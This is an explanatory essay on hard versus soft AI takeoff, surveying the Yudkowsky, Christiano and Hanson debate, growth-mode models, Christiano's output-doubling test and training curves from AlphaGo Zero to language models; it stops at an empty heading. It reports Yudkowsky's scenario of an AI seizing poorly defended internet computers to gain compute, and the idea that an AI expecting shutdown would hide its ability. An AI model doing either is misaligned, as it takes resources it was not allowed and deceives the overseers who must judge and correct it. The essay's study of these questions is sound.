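# Hard and Soft AI Takeoff: Sudden Jumps, Steep Learning Curves and New Systems That Improve Faster

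## What the takeoff debate is about

AI *takeoff* is the transition from AI of roughly human ability, or somewhat below it, to AI far beyond human ability (superintelligence). A *hard* or fast takeoff is so abrupt that the world sees little of its effect beforehand. In a *soft* takeoff, also called slow or continuous, weaker systems come first and already have large effects, though the whole transition may still take very little calendar time. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used the sound effect "FOOM" for the extreme form in his 2008 post *Hard Takeoff*, and others adopted the term.

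The usual reason for expecting a takeoff is that AI can help build better AI. Scott Alexander gives an example in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*. A coding assistant might do 1% of the work of making a new AI system, and a later one might do 5%, or half. An artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do anything a human can, would do all of it, working faster than people and in millions of copies. Alexander expects takeoff once this feedback starts to matter.

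It is unclear where a takeoff begins and ends. The LessWrong wiki's entry on *AI Takeoff* puts the end at a system capable enough to control the fate of civilization and the beginning at "a certain threshold of capability", which could be almost anything. The choice of start and end points affects how fast a takeoff appears. Tom Davidson, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), gave about even odds that less than three years would separate AI able to do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy from AI able to do all of them. When he counted only tasks in AI research and development, the odds of covering the same range in under three years fell to about 30%. His assumptions were the same in both cases. He expects AI to be doing more than a fifth of AI research by the time it can do a fifth of the economy's tasks, so the economy-wide measure starts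 when progress is already quick. The forecast is old by now, but it shows why an estimate of takeoff speed needs a stated start and end.

### Why "slow" misleads

Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who probably did most to popularize the phrase "slow takeoff", used it to mean a continuous acceleration across the broader economy or a large firm, in contrast to a breakthrough within a small group. *Takeoff speeds* (2018) argues that the "slow" version gives AI a larger impact on the world, sooner. According to his shorter post from the same year, *Arguments about fast takeoff*, powerful AGI arrives in a slow takeoff when "everything is already going crazy". In a fast takeoff, it arrives in a world that looks much like 2018, except that somebody is about to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Most people who hear "slow takeoff" think instead of a takeoff that lasts more years,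 and the wiki entry encourages this reading by describing a soft takeoff as self-improvement over years or decades.

A soft takeoff could even be shorter than a hard one, as the LessWrong writer Raemon argues in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*. If progress is smooth, people use each generation of AI to build the next, and the gains compound throughout. If progress is sharp, nobody seriously applies AI to AI development until near the end, and until then progress continues at the ordinary human rate. Raemon holds this view only weakly, as an expectation about the average case. One reader replied that Christiano's "slow" had meant something like the Industrial Revolution a hundred times faster, or about a year and a half. Another thought Christiano had historically expected more like five to ten years.

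Yudkowsky objects to the word "sooner". In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of their written exchanges, he calls that way of putting it disingenuous. He argues that people who believe ability ramps up gradually usually also believe superintelligence is further off, so, measured from today, they expect AI's large effects later than he does. On his version of the graph, the slow line starts to climb a little before the fast line peaks, and it reaches the top afterwards. The soft view would put the large effects sooner if both sides shared an end date. For example, if two forecasters both put superintelligence twenty years away, the soft one might expect a transformed economy by year sixteen, while the hard one might expect year nineteen to look much like year ten.

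He seems to be right about the people. But his objection is about dates, and a soft takeoff is defined by large effects coming before superintelligence, however far off both may be. On that reading, the objection doesn't refute Christiano's position, and "soft" is a better name for it than "slow".

### How the argument developed

The idea behind the takeoff debate dates to the 1960s. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though most writers date it to 1965), the statistician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

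Good did not settle whether the explosion would happen inside one machine or across a whole civilization. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this at length on a blog in late 2008, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). The debate's lasting contribution was to ask whether a single system or a small team could outpace the rest of the world. Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team in the 1960s set out to build computer tools that would help them build better computer tools. They pioneered the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, then lost most of their funding in the early 1970s without displacing anyone. Hanson thought this was because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community. Yudkowsky found the comparison "flabbergasting".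 He argued that human inventors had always improved their tools but not their brains, whereas a self-improving AI would also improve the intelligence doing the inventing.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a wide public and offered a simple formula: the rate of improvement equals the effort applied divided by "recalcitrance", or how hard the system is to improve further. Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (24 February 2018) argued that weaker AI would transform the world first, and proposed a test of that claim based on world output. Sammy Martin's *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* (2020) distinguished between progress that breaks from its earlier pattern and progress that is only very fast. Ben Garfinkel's *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (2020) treated the sudden emergence of AGI and an explosive aftermath as separate hypotheses, so that someone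 could accept either without the other.

On 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky went through *Takeoff speeds* passage by passage in a chat channel, and then he and Christiano talked. Their conversations mostly showed that neither could easily name a prediction on which they differed. According to Alexander's account in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, they spent most of the live discussion trying to work out where they disagreed. Both expect steady growth, but Yudkowsky expects it to end with everybody suddenly dying, so their forecasts are the same for most of the period before that. Neither man's position was as pure as the labels suggest, and Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

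Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom* (June 2025), the most recent major contribution, moved the argument from today's systems to a kind of AI that nobody has built yet and that might be strong from the start.

### Two curves

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from using "progress" for two different graphs. The *training curve* plots one system's ability against the computation or time spent training it. The *frontier curve* plots the ability of the best system that exists at each date.

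Suppose a test of general ability runs from 0 to 100, and the frontier, the best score of any system so far, is 70. A laboratory trains a new system for ten weeks. The system's score rises from 0 to 50 in the first two weeks, reaches 70 by the end of the ninth, and finishes at 75. The steep early rise in its training curve does not move the frontier, because an older system had already passed 50. The frontier stays at 70 for nine weeks and then rises to 75. If laboratories produce one such improvement a year, the frontier rises by five points a year.

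Now the laboratory tries a different *paradigm*, a family of AI methods with its own basic way of learning. (Large language models are one paradigm.) The new system also trains for ten weeks, and its training curve is a straight line, rising 9.5 points a week to 95. Late in the eighth week it passes the previous frontier of 75, and in the remaining two weeks or so it raises the frontier by twenty points, which would have taken four years at the old rate. If we count only systems that the public can use, the entire rise happens on the day of release.

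So the system that learned in a sudden burst barely moved the frontier, while the one that learned at a constant rate moved it a lot. The numbers are invented, and real training runs are messier. But to infer a jump in the field from one system's fast learning, or the reverse, we would still need to know how good the existing systems were and how capable the new one was when it stopped improving.

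### What hard-takeoff proponents might be predicting

A prediction of "hard takeoff" could mean at least three things: a discontinuity in one system's learning, a discontinuity in the growth of the whole field, or the arrival of new systems that improve faster than existing ones and overtake them. The early texts contain something like each of these.

*Hard Takeoff* gives a clear example of a break within one system. Yudkowsky imagines an AI running on a thousand processors and improving itself so slowly that the changes it has already identified would take another fifty years to make. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rents many more. Its design is unchanged, but with far more computing power behind each improvement, further improvements follow sooner and the AI takes off.

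Christiano argues against the view that takeoff will be fast, which he describes as growth of the whole economy going from 3% a year to 3,000% a year without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky does not recognize his own view in this description and does not think a graph of economic growth is relevant. He mainly expects growth to stay at about 5% a year until everyone falls over dead within seconds, so that no year of 3,000% growth ever occurs.

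The idea of a newcomer that improves faster appears in 2008, when Hanson tried to write out Yudkowsky's argument for him. Hanson wrote that a machine can rewrite its own code, so its intelligence can grow faster than a human brain's, and that a system with a faster growth rate eventually wins, whatever its initial disadvantage. This argument doesn't require a break in the growth curve, because the newcomer could start well behind and overtake on a smooth path. Yudkowsky answered with a different argument, based on feedback. An AI that uses its ideas to improve itself gets a curve that is flat below some threshold and goes FOOM above it, and the whole prediction depends on that break.

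It matters which of the three predictions a person means, because each calls for different evidence. A sudden improvement halfway through a training run is evidence about how single systems learn, but it is little evidence of whether the whole field will accelerate. Similarly, a century of smooth economic growth does not rule out a new system that improves faster than earlier ones. The question is which of these predictions the arguments for a hard takeoff support, and how well.

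### What both sides expect once AI surpasses human researchers

Christiano and Yudkowsky mostly agree about the late stage. Christiano writes that the main disagreement is not about what happens once superintelligent AI exists. He expects people to use powerful AI to develop better AI, leading to runaway growth. Even Hanson, who argued for gradual takeoff in 2008, had used earlier accelerations in human history to suggest that a future economy could double every month, and Yudkowsky objected that a self-improving AI need not be that slow. Agreement among a few people who share many premises does not show that they are right, and the growth they describe depends on AI first becoming better than humans at research. But since Christiano and Yudkowsky both expect very rapid progress after that point, evidence of it would not show which of them is right.

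They disagree about the period before AGI. Christiano's basic argument is that a worse version of something is easier to build, and that a somewhat worse AGI would have almost as big an impact as AGI itself. If both are true, the world changes a great deal before AGI arrives. He thinks the historical record supports this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He says he would be fairly persuaded of a fast takeoff if the arguments for it were anywhere near as strong as the arguments that nuclear weapons would bring a sudden change.

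Yudkowsky more or less grants that worse versions come first. He notes that about an hour before the first nuclear pile went critical in Chicago, there was a pile that was almost critical. But he rejects the premise about impact, because a precursor with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the effect. He thinks Christiano keeps relying on the intuition that it must.

He also expects weaker AI to have little visible effect even if it turns out to be very capable. Regulators can keep self-driving cars off the road for years after the cars work. And an AI that expects people to shut it down if they learn how capable it is has a motive to appear weaker than it is. Ability could then rise smoothly and the takeoff would still be hard, because hardly anyone outside would have expected it.

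## Jumps, changes of slope and changes of growth mode

"Discontinuity" has to mean something more definite than a lot of change in a short time, because Christiano can expect enormous growth and still call the takeoff soft. Yudkowsky can also expect a hard takeoff while accepting that ability rises smoothly. People in the debate use the word for three different things, and they often mistake a fourth thing for a discontinuity.

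### Four shapes of fast progress

Suppose the best AI system scores 75 on a test with no maximum, and the best score has risen by five points a year since records began.

A *level jump* is a sudden rise in the score itself. For example, the best score has been rising by five points a year when a new system raises it from 75 to 95 overnight, skipping the scores in between. Progress then continues as before. People usually measure such a jump in years of progress at the old rate, so this is a four-year jump.

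A *slope change*, or kink, is a sudden change in the rate of improvement. The best score is still 75 on the day of the kink, but it then rises by 25 points a year. After one year the score is 100 with either the jump or the kink, so somebody who checked only once a year could not yet tell them apart. After two years it is 105 with the jump and 125 with the kink.

A *growth mode* is a period in which growth follows one rule, such as "output doubles every fifteen years", and a change of growth mode happens when another rule replaces it. The change often shows up as a kink in the graph, but if the new rule takes over gradually, the graph bends without a corner. Kinks can also appear without a lasting change of rule. For example, a one-year burst of progress puts two kinks in the graph, one when it starts and one when it ends.

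Steep growth under a single rule can be mistaken for a change of growth mode. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, while in *hyperbolic* growth the doubling time keeps shrinking. For example, suppose y = C/(16 − t), where y is output, t is time in years and C is a constant. Output grows at a rate of 1/(16 − t), which is 6.25% a year at the start, 12.5% after eight years and 100% after fifteen. Throughout, the growth rate is proportional to output (dy/dt = y²/C), which can happen when output feeds back into growth. The formula gives infinite output at sixteen years, so in practice the rule has to fail before then.

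Living through the last few years of that curve might feel much like living through a break, but people could have predicted the curve's end earlier. An observer in year eight who knows the rule and measures growth of 12.5% can divide one by 0.125 and conclude that eight years remain. If growth instead runs at a steady 3% and then switches to something far faster, an observer can't work out the date of the switch from measurements of the steady period.

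None of this is continuity in the mathematical sense. Even an "overnight" jump takes some time, and Issawiki's *Continuous takeoff*, an entry in an online reference on AI risk, points out that even a hard takeoff can be modelled as a continuous function.

Martin's *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes discontinuous progress from progress that is only fast. By his criterion, AI progress is discontinuous only if it switches to a new growth mode and the switch appears as a step in either ability or the rate at which ability changes. Progress can be fast within a single growth mode, as long as that mode is hyperbolic or similarly steep. He therefore counts the last ten thousand years of world output as continuous but fast, even though the Industrial Revolution looks like an explosion on that scale.

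Martin applies the same distinction to a diagram in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He reads Bostrom's curve as having no jump in level but two kinks, one when AI reaches the human level and one when AI starts doing most of the work of improving itself. Martin draws a second curve on the same axes that speeds up steadily from the start. The two curves are about equally steep once AI is superhuman, but Martin's reaches that level sooner.

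The criterion works well for telling "fast" from "discontinuous", but less well for distinguishing between types of discontinuity. The jump from 75 to 95 in the example is a discontinuity, but the old rule of five points a year continues afterwards, so it is hard to say what the new growth mode is. A gradual change of mode is also hard to classify, because the rule changes but no step appears. Economic history seems to contain a case of this.

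### One accelerating curve or several modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output that begin two million years ago. (Most people date the paper to 2000, when he revised it.) Nobody has output figures for nearly all of that time, so the economic historian Brad De Long estimated output from population, relying on consumption per person having barely changed for most of history. Hanson substituted newer population estimates for the earliest dates.

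He first added four exponential curves together, which fitted with an average error of 1.8%. One of the four had a doubling time of 58 years and no obvious meaning. It seemed to be there only because a plain sum makes the arrival of industry too abrupt. So he tried a formula with an adjustable sharpness, (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a), where x is the old mode's output and y the new one's. With a = 1 this is the plain sum. With a very large, the economy simply follows whichever mode is bigger and the switch is instant, and with a close to zero the changeover drags on. Now three modes were enough, with an error of 1.7%:

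| Mode | Doubling time | When it became the largest | Sharpness of the change (a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2,000,000 BC | not estimated |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 0.094 |

Each mode grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before. Farming replaced hunting sharply, which Hanson thinks makes sense because the two competed for the same land and labor. With industry, growth sped up gradually over a long period. Better farming freed workers for industry, and industrial techniques improved farming. Only the change to farming would clearly meet Martin's criterion, though the change to industry made more difference to how people live now.

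The rival approach fits one hyperbola to the whole record. The best-known example is a 1960 article in *Science* by Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", which extrapolated world population to infinity on that date. The date passed last month without the prediction coming true. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has studied these models, traces a line of work from von Foerster through the economist Michael Kremer to Hanson. Kremer took the population record back a million years, and Hanson was the first to use economic output over such a long period. When Hanson fitted a hyperbola to his own data for comparison, it reached infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10%.

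The gap between 10% and 1.7% is weaker evidence for separate modes than it looks. A sum of four exponentials has eight numbers to adjust and a simple hyperbola has two or three, so the sum should fit better, and many of the 54 points are guesses. Hanson's preferred model also hasn't done well since. It placed the world midway through a transition to doubling every 6.3 years, whereas Astral Codex Ten puts the recent doubling time at about 25 years. Hanson had already seen the three-mode model miss in a test using only data up to 1900. It predicted that output would grow 22-fold in the twentieth century, but output grew 37-fold. (The four-curve sum gave 35.) He concluded that his models were better at growth rates than at dates.

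Someone who believes growth follows a single accelerating curve can also explain the recent slowdown, since earlier slowdowns, as Open Philanthropy notes, each ended in a burst of innovation. *A note on historical economic growth* treats it as beyond dispute that growth has been far faster since the Industrial Revolution than before, but leaves open whether the cause was continuous acceleration or a new growth mode. That seems about right, because the data are too poor to settle the question.

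If one rule has been accelerating growth all along, growth rates should rise before the economy is transformed, but if history is a sequence of growth modes, the next one could start while growth looks ordinary. Assuming the next mode is as much faster than industry as earlier modes were than their predecessors, Hanson got a doubling time of about two weeks. In his scenario, the new mode first has a noticeable effect in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before. He offered this as what follows if the pattern holds, and in the abstract of his final version he wrote only that the record "weakly suggests" it.

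A new mode need not be invisible before it takes over, however. Hanson noticed that the number of scientific journals was already doubling every fifteen years from about 1750, when world output took roughly a century to double. Somebody who had known to count journals might have seen the industrial growth rate well over a century before it reached the whole economy. (Knowing to count journals is of course the difficult part.)

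### Christiano's test

Christiano's test can be applied without deciding which rule the economy follows. In *Takeoff speeds* he predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He also predicted a complete eight-year doubling before the first two-year one. He reasoned that before AI can make output grow by 100% in a year, somewhat weaker AI will be able to make it grow by perhaps 50%, and that the two will probably be years apart.

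"Before" has to mean that the four-year interval has ended when the one-year interval begins. If it only had to end first, almost anything would pass. Suppose an economy grows at 3% a year and then switches overnight to doubling every year. The first one-year doubling runs from the switch to its first anniversary. But output also doubles over the four years ending about ten and a half months after the switch, with nearly all of the growth coming in those last months. On the looser reading this economy passes, which can't be what Christiano meant.

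It fails on the strict reading because no four-year doubling finishes before the switch. Four years of 3% growth add up to less than 13%.

The hyperbola y = C/(16 − t) passes. Output doubles between year 0 and year 8, again by year 12, again by year 14 and again by year 15, so the doublings take eight, four, two and one years. People would have two years between the end of the four-year doubling in year 12 and the start of the first one-year doubling in year 14. By year 12, output would already be four times its starting level.

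Christiano's test checks whether the economy changes a lot before it changes beyond recognition, which is not quite the same as detecting discontinuities. This is closer to what people want to know about takeoff than whether growth has a sudden break. Suppose growth jumps overnight from 3% to 20% a year, stays there for five years, and then jumps overnight to doubling every year. Four years at 20% more than double output, so the economy passes despite two sharp breaks. Now suppose instead that a single rule makes the growth rate rise with the cube of output. Each doubling then takes an eighth as long as the last, and an eight-year doubling is followed directly by a one-year doubling. Any four-year period in which output doubles overlaps the first one-year doubling, so this economy fails without any break. The dividing line is where each doubling takes a quarter as long as the one before.

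Christiano thought there was a roughly 30% chance that takeoff would fail this test, with a one-year doubling and no four-year doubling before it. He gave only 10 to 20% to the more extreme kind of world that Yudkowsky imagines, so a fair part of his 30% must be for takeoffs that fail the test but fall well short of FOOM.

At first he described the threshold as one that would break any plausible historical precedent. The available estimates suggest he was wrong. In a study for the research group AI Impacts, Kokotajlo searched estimates of world output for any doubling that had not followed an earlier doubling at most four times as long. He found two. Output doubled in the thousand years between 4000 and 3000 BC, and it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It also seems to have doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, with no sign of an earlier doubling in 24,000 years or less.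 At the rate of growth just before that period, a doubling would have taken around 45,000 years. The second case is less certain because the records are sparse, but it coincides with the beginning of agriculture.

When a reader raised this, Christiano agreed that he had been wrong. He was somewhat skeptical of the figures and suspected that later revisions would reduce the accelerations, but he accepted that a factor of four would still not seem outlandish. He now describes a failed test as something like the agricultural revolution sped up ten thousand times.

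The Industrial Revolution is not on Kokotajlo's list, so by this test it was a slow takeoff, while farming was a fast one. This matches Hanson's estimates of how sharp each change was, but it isn't independent confirmation because both men relied mainly on De Long's series. Still, one apparent precedent in two changes of growth mode is enough to make a failed test conceivable, and it fits Christiano's 30% better than it fits his original description of the threshold.

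### World output may show nothing

Yudkowsky thinks world output is the wrong thing to watch. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he accepts the test if an AI that consumes the solar system over a few days counts as the first one-year doubling, and he is then happy to argue that no four-year doubling will come before it. He thinks world output tends to return to its trend after almost any disturbance. In his view, an AI that can build its own advanced nanotechnology could leave the trend for good, but weaker AI could not, because growth is limited mostly by lack of permission. People can already design a vaccine in a day, he points out, but then spend far longer getting approval to sell it. Governments that wanted to double output could open their borders and let people build houses, but they don't, and he expects them to restrict an AI that builds houses in the same way.

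Christiano answered with a list of things that AI could improve, including factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and mining equipment. Some jurisdictions might refuse to build them, but he thought it unlikely that the whole world would. He conceded that a hard takeoff would be very likely if people declined to use AI to speed up AI research for reasons unrelated to its ability, and then one day changed their minds.

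They did find one observation that both would count as evidence. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe, compared with the 3 or 4% usual at the time. Yudkowsky said this would look like the beginning of Christiano's forecast, provided AI was clearly the cause and the economy was not just recovering from a pandemic. Christiano pointed out that Yudkowsky could not collect on such a bet until the catastrophe happened.

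History supports Yudkowsky's claim about the trend better than it supports his explanation. *Why I think AI take off is relatively slow* notes that North American growth has been far from 2% in remarkably few years since 1600, despite a complete change in technology, and admits to having no satisfactory model of why. The essay treats this as evidence for a soft takeoff. But if growth stayed near 2% through steam, electricity and computers, then the arrival of any one technology barely affects it, and Yudkowsky also expects steady growth up to the end.

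Part of the trouble is that statisticians measuring output have to use prices to add up unlike goods. Suppose AI makes half of what people buy ten times cheaper and doesn't change the price of the other half. A basket that used to cost $100 now costs $55. If the first half becomes ten thousand times cheaper instead, the basket costs just over $50. A thousandfold difference in what AI can do lowers the total by only about a tenth.

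Steady AI progress could also fail the test without any regulation. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* separates the part of the economy driven by AI from the rest. If the AI part grows quickly from a tiny base, it hardly affects total output until just before it dominates, so output can take off fast even when the technology takes off slowly. A reply gives a numerical example in which the economy passes the test. It assumes that AI can do the same work as people, so total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within one year when AI output goes from matching human output to three times human output. Over the previous four years, AI output has grown from almost nothing to match human output, which roughly doubles the total, and ordinary growth in human output pushes it past double.

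If AI output instead grows tenfold a year and the rest of the economy grows at 3%, the first one-year doubling begins when AI is producing only an eighth as much as people. Total output has grown by only about a quarter in the preceding four years, so the economy fails the test, even though neither part of it changed its growth rate. In this simple model, the dividing line between passing and failing is close to a tripling of AI output each year.

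So a failed test would not show that AI ability had jumped. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguishes takeoff speed in capabilities, meaning how quickly AI improves around the human level, from takeoff speed in impact, which includes changes in world output. For the same reason, *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* suggests a separate term for a world in which people have very strong AI tools that are not making everybody rich. A passed test would be more informative, because if AI doubles world output in four years and the world survives, then weaker systems have had large effects first, which is what a soft takeoff means.

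### Whether it all depends on the graph

Yudkowsky's other objection applies to any curve, not only to output. He says people can always find some part of a process that was continuous "on some level", but something sudden can still happen to them. Alexander illustrates this in Astral Codex Ten with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Somebody reports an improving benchmark score in a minor journal the year it goes from 5 to 15, and society is transformed the year it goes from 66 to 200. Later, someone identifies the right measure and finds that the pace was the same in both years.

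A commenter on Martin's essay went further and doubted that the distinction describes anything real. The commenter argued that all of physics is smooth at a fine enough scale, while the whole passage from pointed sticks to superintelligence is instantaneous on an evolutionary timescale. The commenter also asked what evidence could show whether an AI that gained total power within a millisecond had progressed continuously or just very quickly.

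Any smoothly rising curve becomes a straight line if we stretch the vertical axis in the right way. For an exponential we plot the logarithm, and for the hyperbola above we plot −1/y. We can also straighten out a change of growth mode. Suppose output doubles every sixteen years until it reaches 100, and every year after that. The kink disappears if the axis gives each doubling above 100 a sixteenth of the height of each doubling below 100. Calling a curve smooth or kinked is therefore meaningful only if we name the axis.

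But stretching the axis doesn't change which systems existed or when AI reached a milestone. If the best system's score goes from 75 to 95 and no system in between ever existed, a different scale can make the gap look small, but people still never had a system that scored 85 to use and study. Similarly, if AI can do a fifth of the world's AI research on one day and all of it on another, the time between those days is the same on every axis. The choice of milestones still matters, as the two sets of odds in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* showed. Christiano's test is also a claim about dates. It needs an agreed measure of output to define "doubling", but otherwise it does not depend on how anyone draws the graph.

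The time span is easier to deal with. A change that takes ten years looks like a corner on a graph of a million years and a gentle slope on a graph of one month, and both graphs are accurate. For takeoff, the relevant span is roughly the time people need to notice what is happening and respond. By that standard, the millisecond AI is a discontinuity, even if its curve looks smooth on a shorter time scale.

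The vertical axis is harder, because people can pick it afterwards. When Christiano asked whether they could at least agree that AI researchers make progress at some measurable speed, Yudkowsky replied, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" He felt that things had gone faster in 2015–2017 than in 2018–2020, but he could not say which things. Christiano suggested measuring how quickly the computation needed for a fixed task falls, or how quickly revenue or the quality of results rises for a fixed investment. For a game like Go, he would count the points gained per year in Elo, the standard rating of playing strength. Yudkowsky thought the first measure would be "a cool thing to measure" but not obviously relevant to anything important.

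It helps to choose the measure in advance, and to choose one that people already cared about. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds that single advances rarely bring more than about ten years' progress at once, but it limits this finding to "natural and desirable metrics", which excludes the axis with the squeezed doublings. Christiano made a related demand of Yudkowsky. If several reasonable measures exist and Yudkowsky expects important changes to show up as jumps on some of them, he should give lower odds than Christiano does that any particular line will stay smooth, and the two could bet on it.

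This doesn't solve the problem of a smooth measure that everyone agreed on but that turns out not to be the one that mattered. Readers of the exchange argued over an example, OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Matthew Barnett plotted the scores of successive models on a standard test of how well they predict text, and found GPT-3 only a year or two ahead of the earlier trend. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, replied that nobody had cared about that score for its own sake. He said the surprise was in what the model could do, such as picking up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, and challenged Barnett to name anyone who had predicted those abilities from the trend beforehand. Barnett could not, though he noted that people make very few specific predictions about such things.

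Gwern's argument seems stronger. A trend in prediction scores is evidence about the next score, but it is evidence about what the next system can do only if somebody knows how scores relate to capabilities. If capabilities rise steeply over some range of scores, they can jump even while scores improve steadily.

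## Fast learning inside one system's training

One reading of hard takeoff is that a single system's ability shoots up while a laboratory is training it. This could mean that the training curve is steep, so that the system goes from useless to impressive in days or months. It could also mean that the curve has a break, so that no one could have predicted the rest of the run from measurements of the first part. FOOM instead requires the curve to continue past human level without slowing, so that whatever brings the system to the level of a competent person also takes it far beyond that level in the same run, at much the same pace.

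A learning curve can have any of these features without the others. For example, it could be steep and smooth but flatten just below the level of the best humans, which would not be a takeoff.

### Go and chess

The clearest examples come from programs that learn by self-play, playing millions of games against themselves and adjusting their neural networks towards whatever won. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned Go this way, starting with random moves and only the rules. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) in games, it improved smoothly throughout, with no sudden jump, and overtook the original AlphaGo after 36 hours. The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 had trained for several months. AlphaGo Zero discovered the standard corner openings for itself, from beginners' versions to advanced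 ones, and kept replacing them with better ones.

DeepMind also trained a larger version of AlphaGo Zero for 40 days. On DeepMind's Elo scale, it passed the AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol (3,739) in about three days, matched a stronger successor, AlphaGo Master (4,858), after 21 days, and finished at 5,185. Its rating rose by more than a thousand points a day over the first three days, about 60 a day from then until day 21, and about 17 a day after that.

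AlphaZero, a more general version of the program, learned chess even faster. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) says AlphaZero needed about four hours and 20 million games to become superhuman. After about nine hours and 44 million games, it beat Stockfish, the best chess program of the time. It won while examining only 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, according to DeepMind's paper on the program, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

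The training time in hours is a little misleading because DeepMind used 5,000 specialized chips to generate the games. A single chip would have needed more than two years to generate as many games as they did in four hours, so how steep a training curve looks depends partly on how many chips the laboratory has. A person playing ten games a day would take over five thousand years to play 20 million.

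These runs had no sudden jumps, but they were still steep by any ordinary standard and went well past human level. Progress in Go slowed only far above the best human players, and the curve showed no particular change as it passed their level.

They also moved the frontier much less than they moved themselves. Chess programs had been beating world champions for twenty years when AlphaZero arrived. In Go, AlphaGo Zero climbed from random play to 5,185, but AlphaGo Master had already reached 4,858, so the frontier rose by 327 points. (That was still enough to win 89 games out of 100 against Master.)

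A rating also depends on how long the program can search before each move. *Learning to Play* estimates that look-ahead search was worth around 2,000 points to AlphaGo Zero. Without it, even the 40-day version would have been weaker than the AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol.

Yudkowsky thinks this kind of learning could matter for takeoff. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he points out that humans don't become superhuman at Go by hearing the rules and practicing for a day, but somebody could connect that ability to an early AGI. But self-play works in Go because the program can find out, easily and with certainty, which games it won. More generally, a system can improve by practice wherever it can recognize a good result more reliably than it can produce one. This is true of much of mathematics, where checking a proof is usually easier than finding it, but much less true of running a company, where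 results take years and have many causes.

### Language models and the logarithm

Language models learn mostly by a different method, *pretraining*, in which a model works through an enormous amount of text and learns to predict each next word or piece of a word. Some people who expect a hard takeoff think language models improve quickly at first and then slowly. In their view, pretraining takes a model from random settings to something like human ability within months, but progress then becomes very slow because researchers have to find each further improvement themselves and can't just leave the machines running. They say FOOM assumes a paradigm without this slowdown, in which a single training loop starts from nothing, reaches human level and continues to superintelligence.

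Others reply that progress has not slowed down. Each tenfold increase in computation improves performance by roughly the same amount. The length of the tasks that models can complete has also kept rising, with no obvious change of pace since developers began relying less on larger pretraining runs. The two sides may agree about the growth rates and only be judging them over different spans of time.

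That seems right, and a calculation shows how one rule can make learning look fast early in a run and slow later. Suppose a model's score rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase in computation, and a run of 100 days on a fixed set of chips ends at 70. The model then scored 40 after 2.4 hours, 50 after one day and 60 after ten days, so the last 90 days added only ten points.

Getting to 80 on the same chips would take 1,000 days. The laboratory will probably buy more chips instead, and if it triples its computing power every year, in about two years it can reach 80 with a 100-day run. The same rule accounts for both the very fast rise in a model's score on the first day of training and the rise of about five points a year in the best score.

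(Real runs are less tidy. Developers tune a run to its full length, so a model saved a tenth of the way through is usually somewhat worse than one that finished training with the same amount of computation.)

But the calculation doesn't rule out a FOOM inside one run. Under the logarithmic rule, progress slows as the run continues, so to pass human level at full speed, the system would have to gain far more from each tenfold increase in computation than it did before, or obtain vastly more computation while training. Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario, in which an AI takes over other people's computers, is an example of the second.

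Language models in particular may also slow down near human level, because they learn to imitate human text, and it is easy to collect text by ordinary people but very hard to collect text by people much cleverer than anyone alive. In *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, a thread of notes on LessWrong, Ruthenis follows a related argument, which assumes that language models stay as close to lookup tables as they can. Larger models are better at nearly everything, he says, but developers can't increase their size much faster than they already do. Better data mostly means paying skilled people to write out examples, which does not speed up by itself either. He therefore sees no possibility of a runaway loop through data. This conclusion depends heavily on his assumption about lookup tables, and a system that learns from checked results rather than human examples need not stop at human level.

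The slow passage through the human range surprised some people. Yudkowsky had argued in 2008 that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is tiny on the full scale of possible minds, and many readers took him to mean that AI would cross it almost at once. In 2025 he agreed that he had underestimated how long the crossing would take, but noted that it had so far taken less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. His original point was about how far possible minds extend above Einstein, and a slow crossing is little evidence of that.

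### Whether abilities appear suddenly

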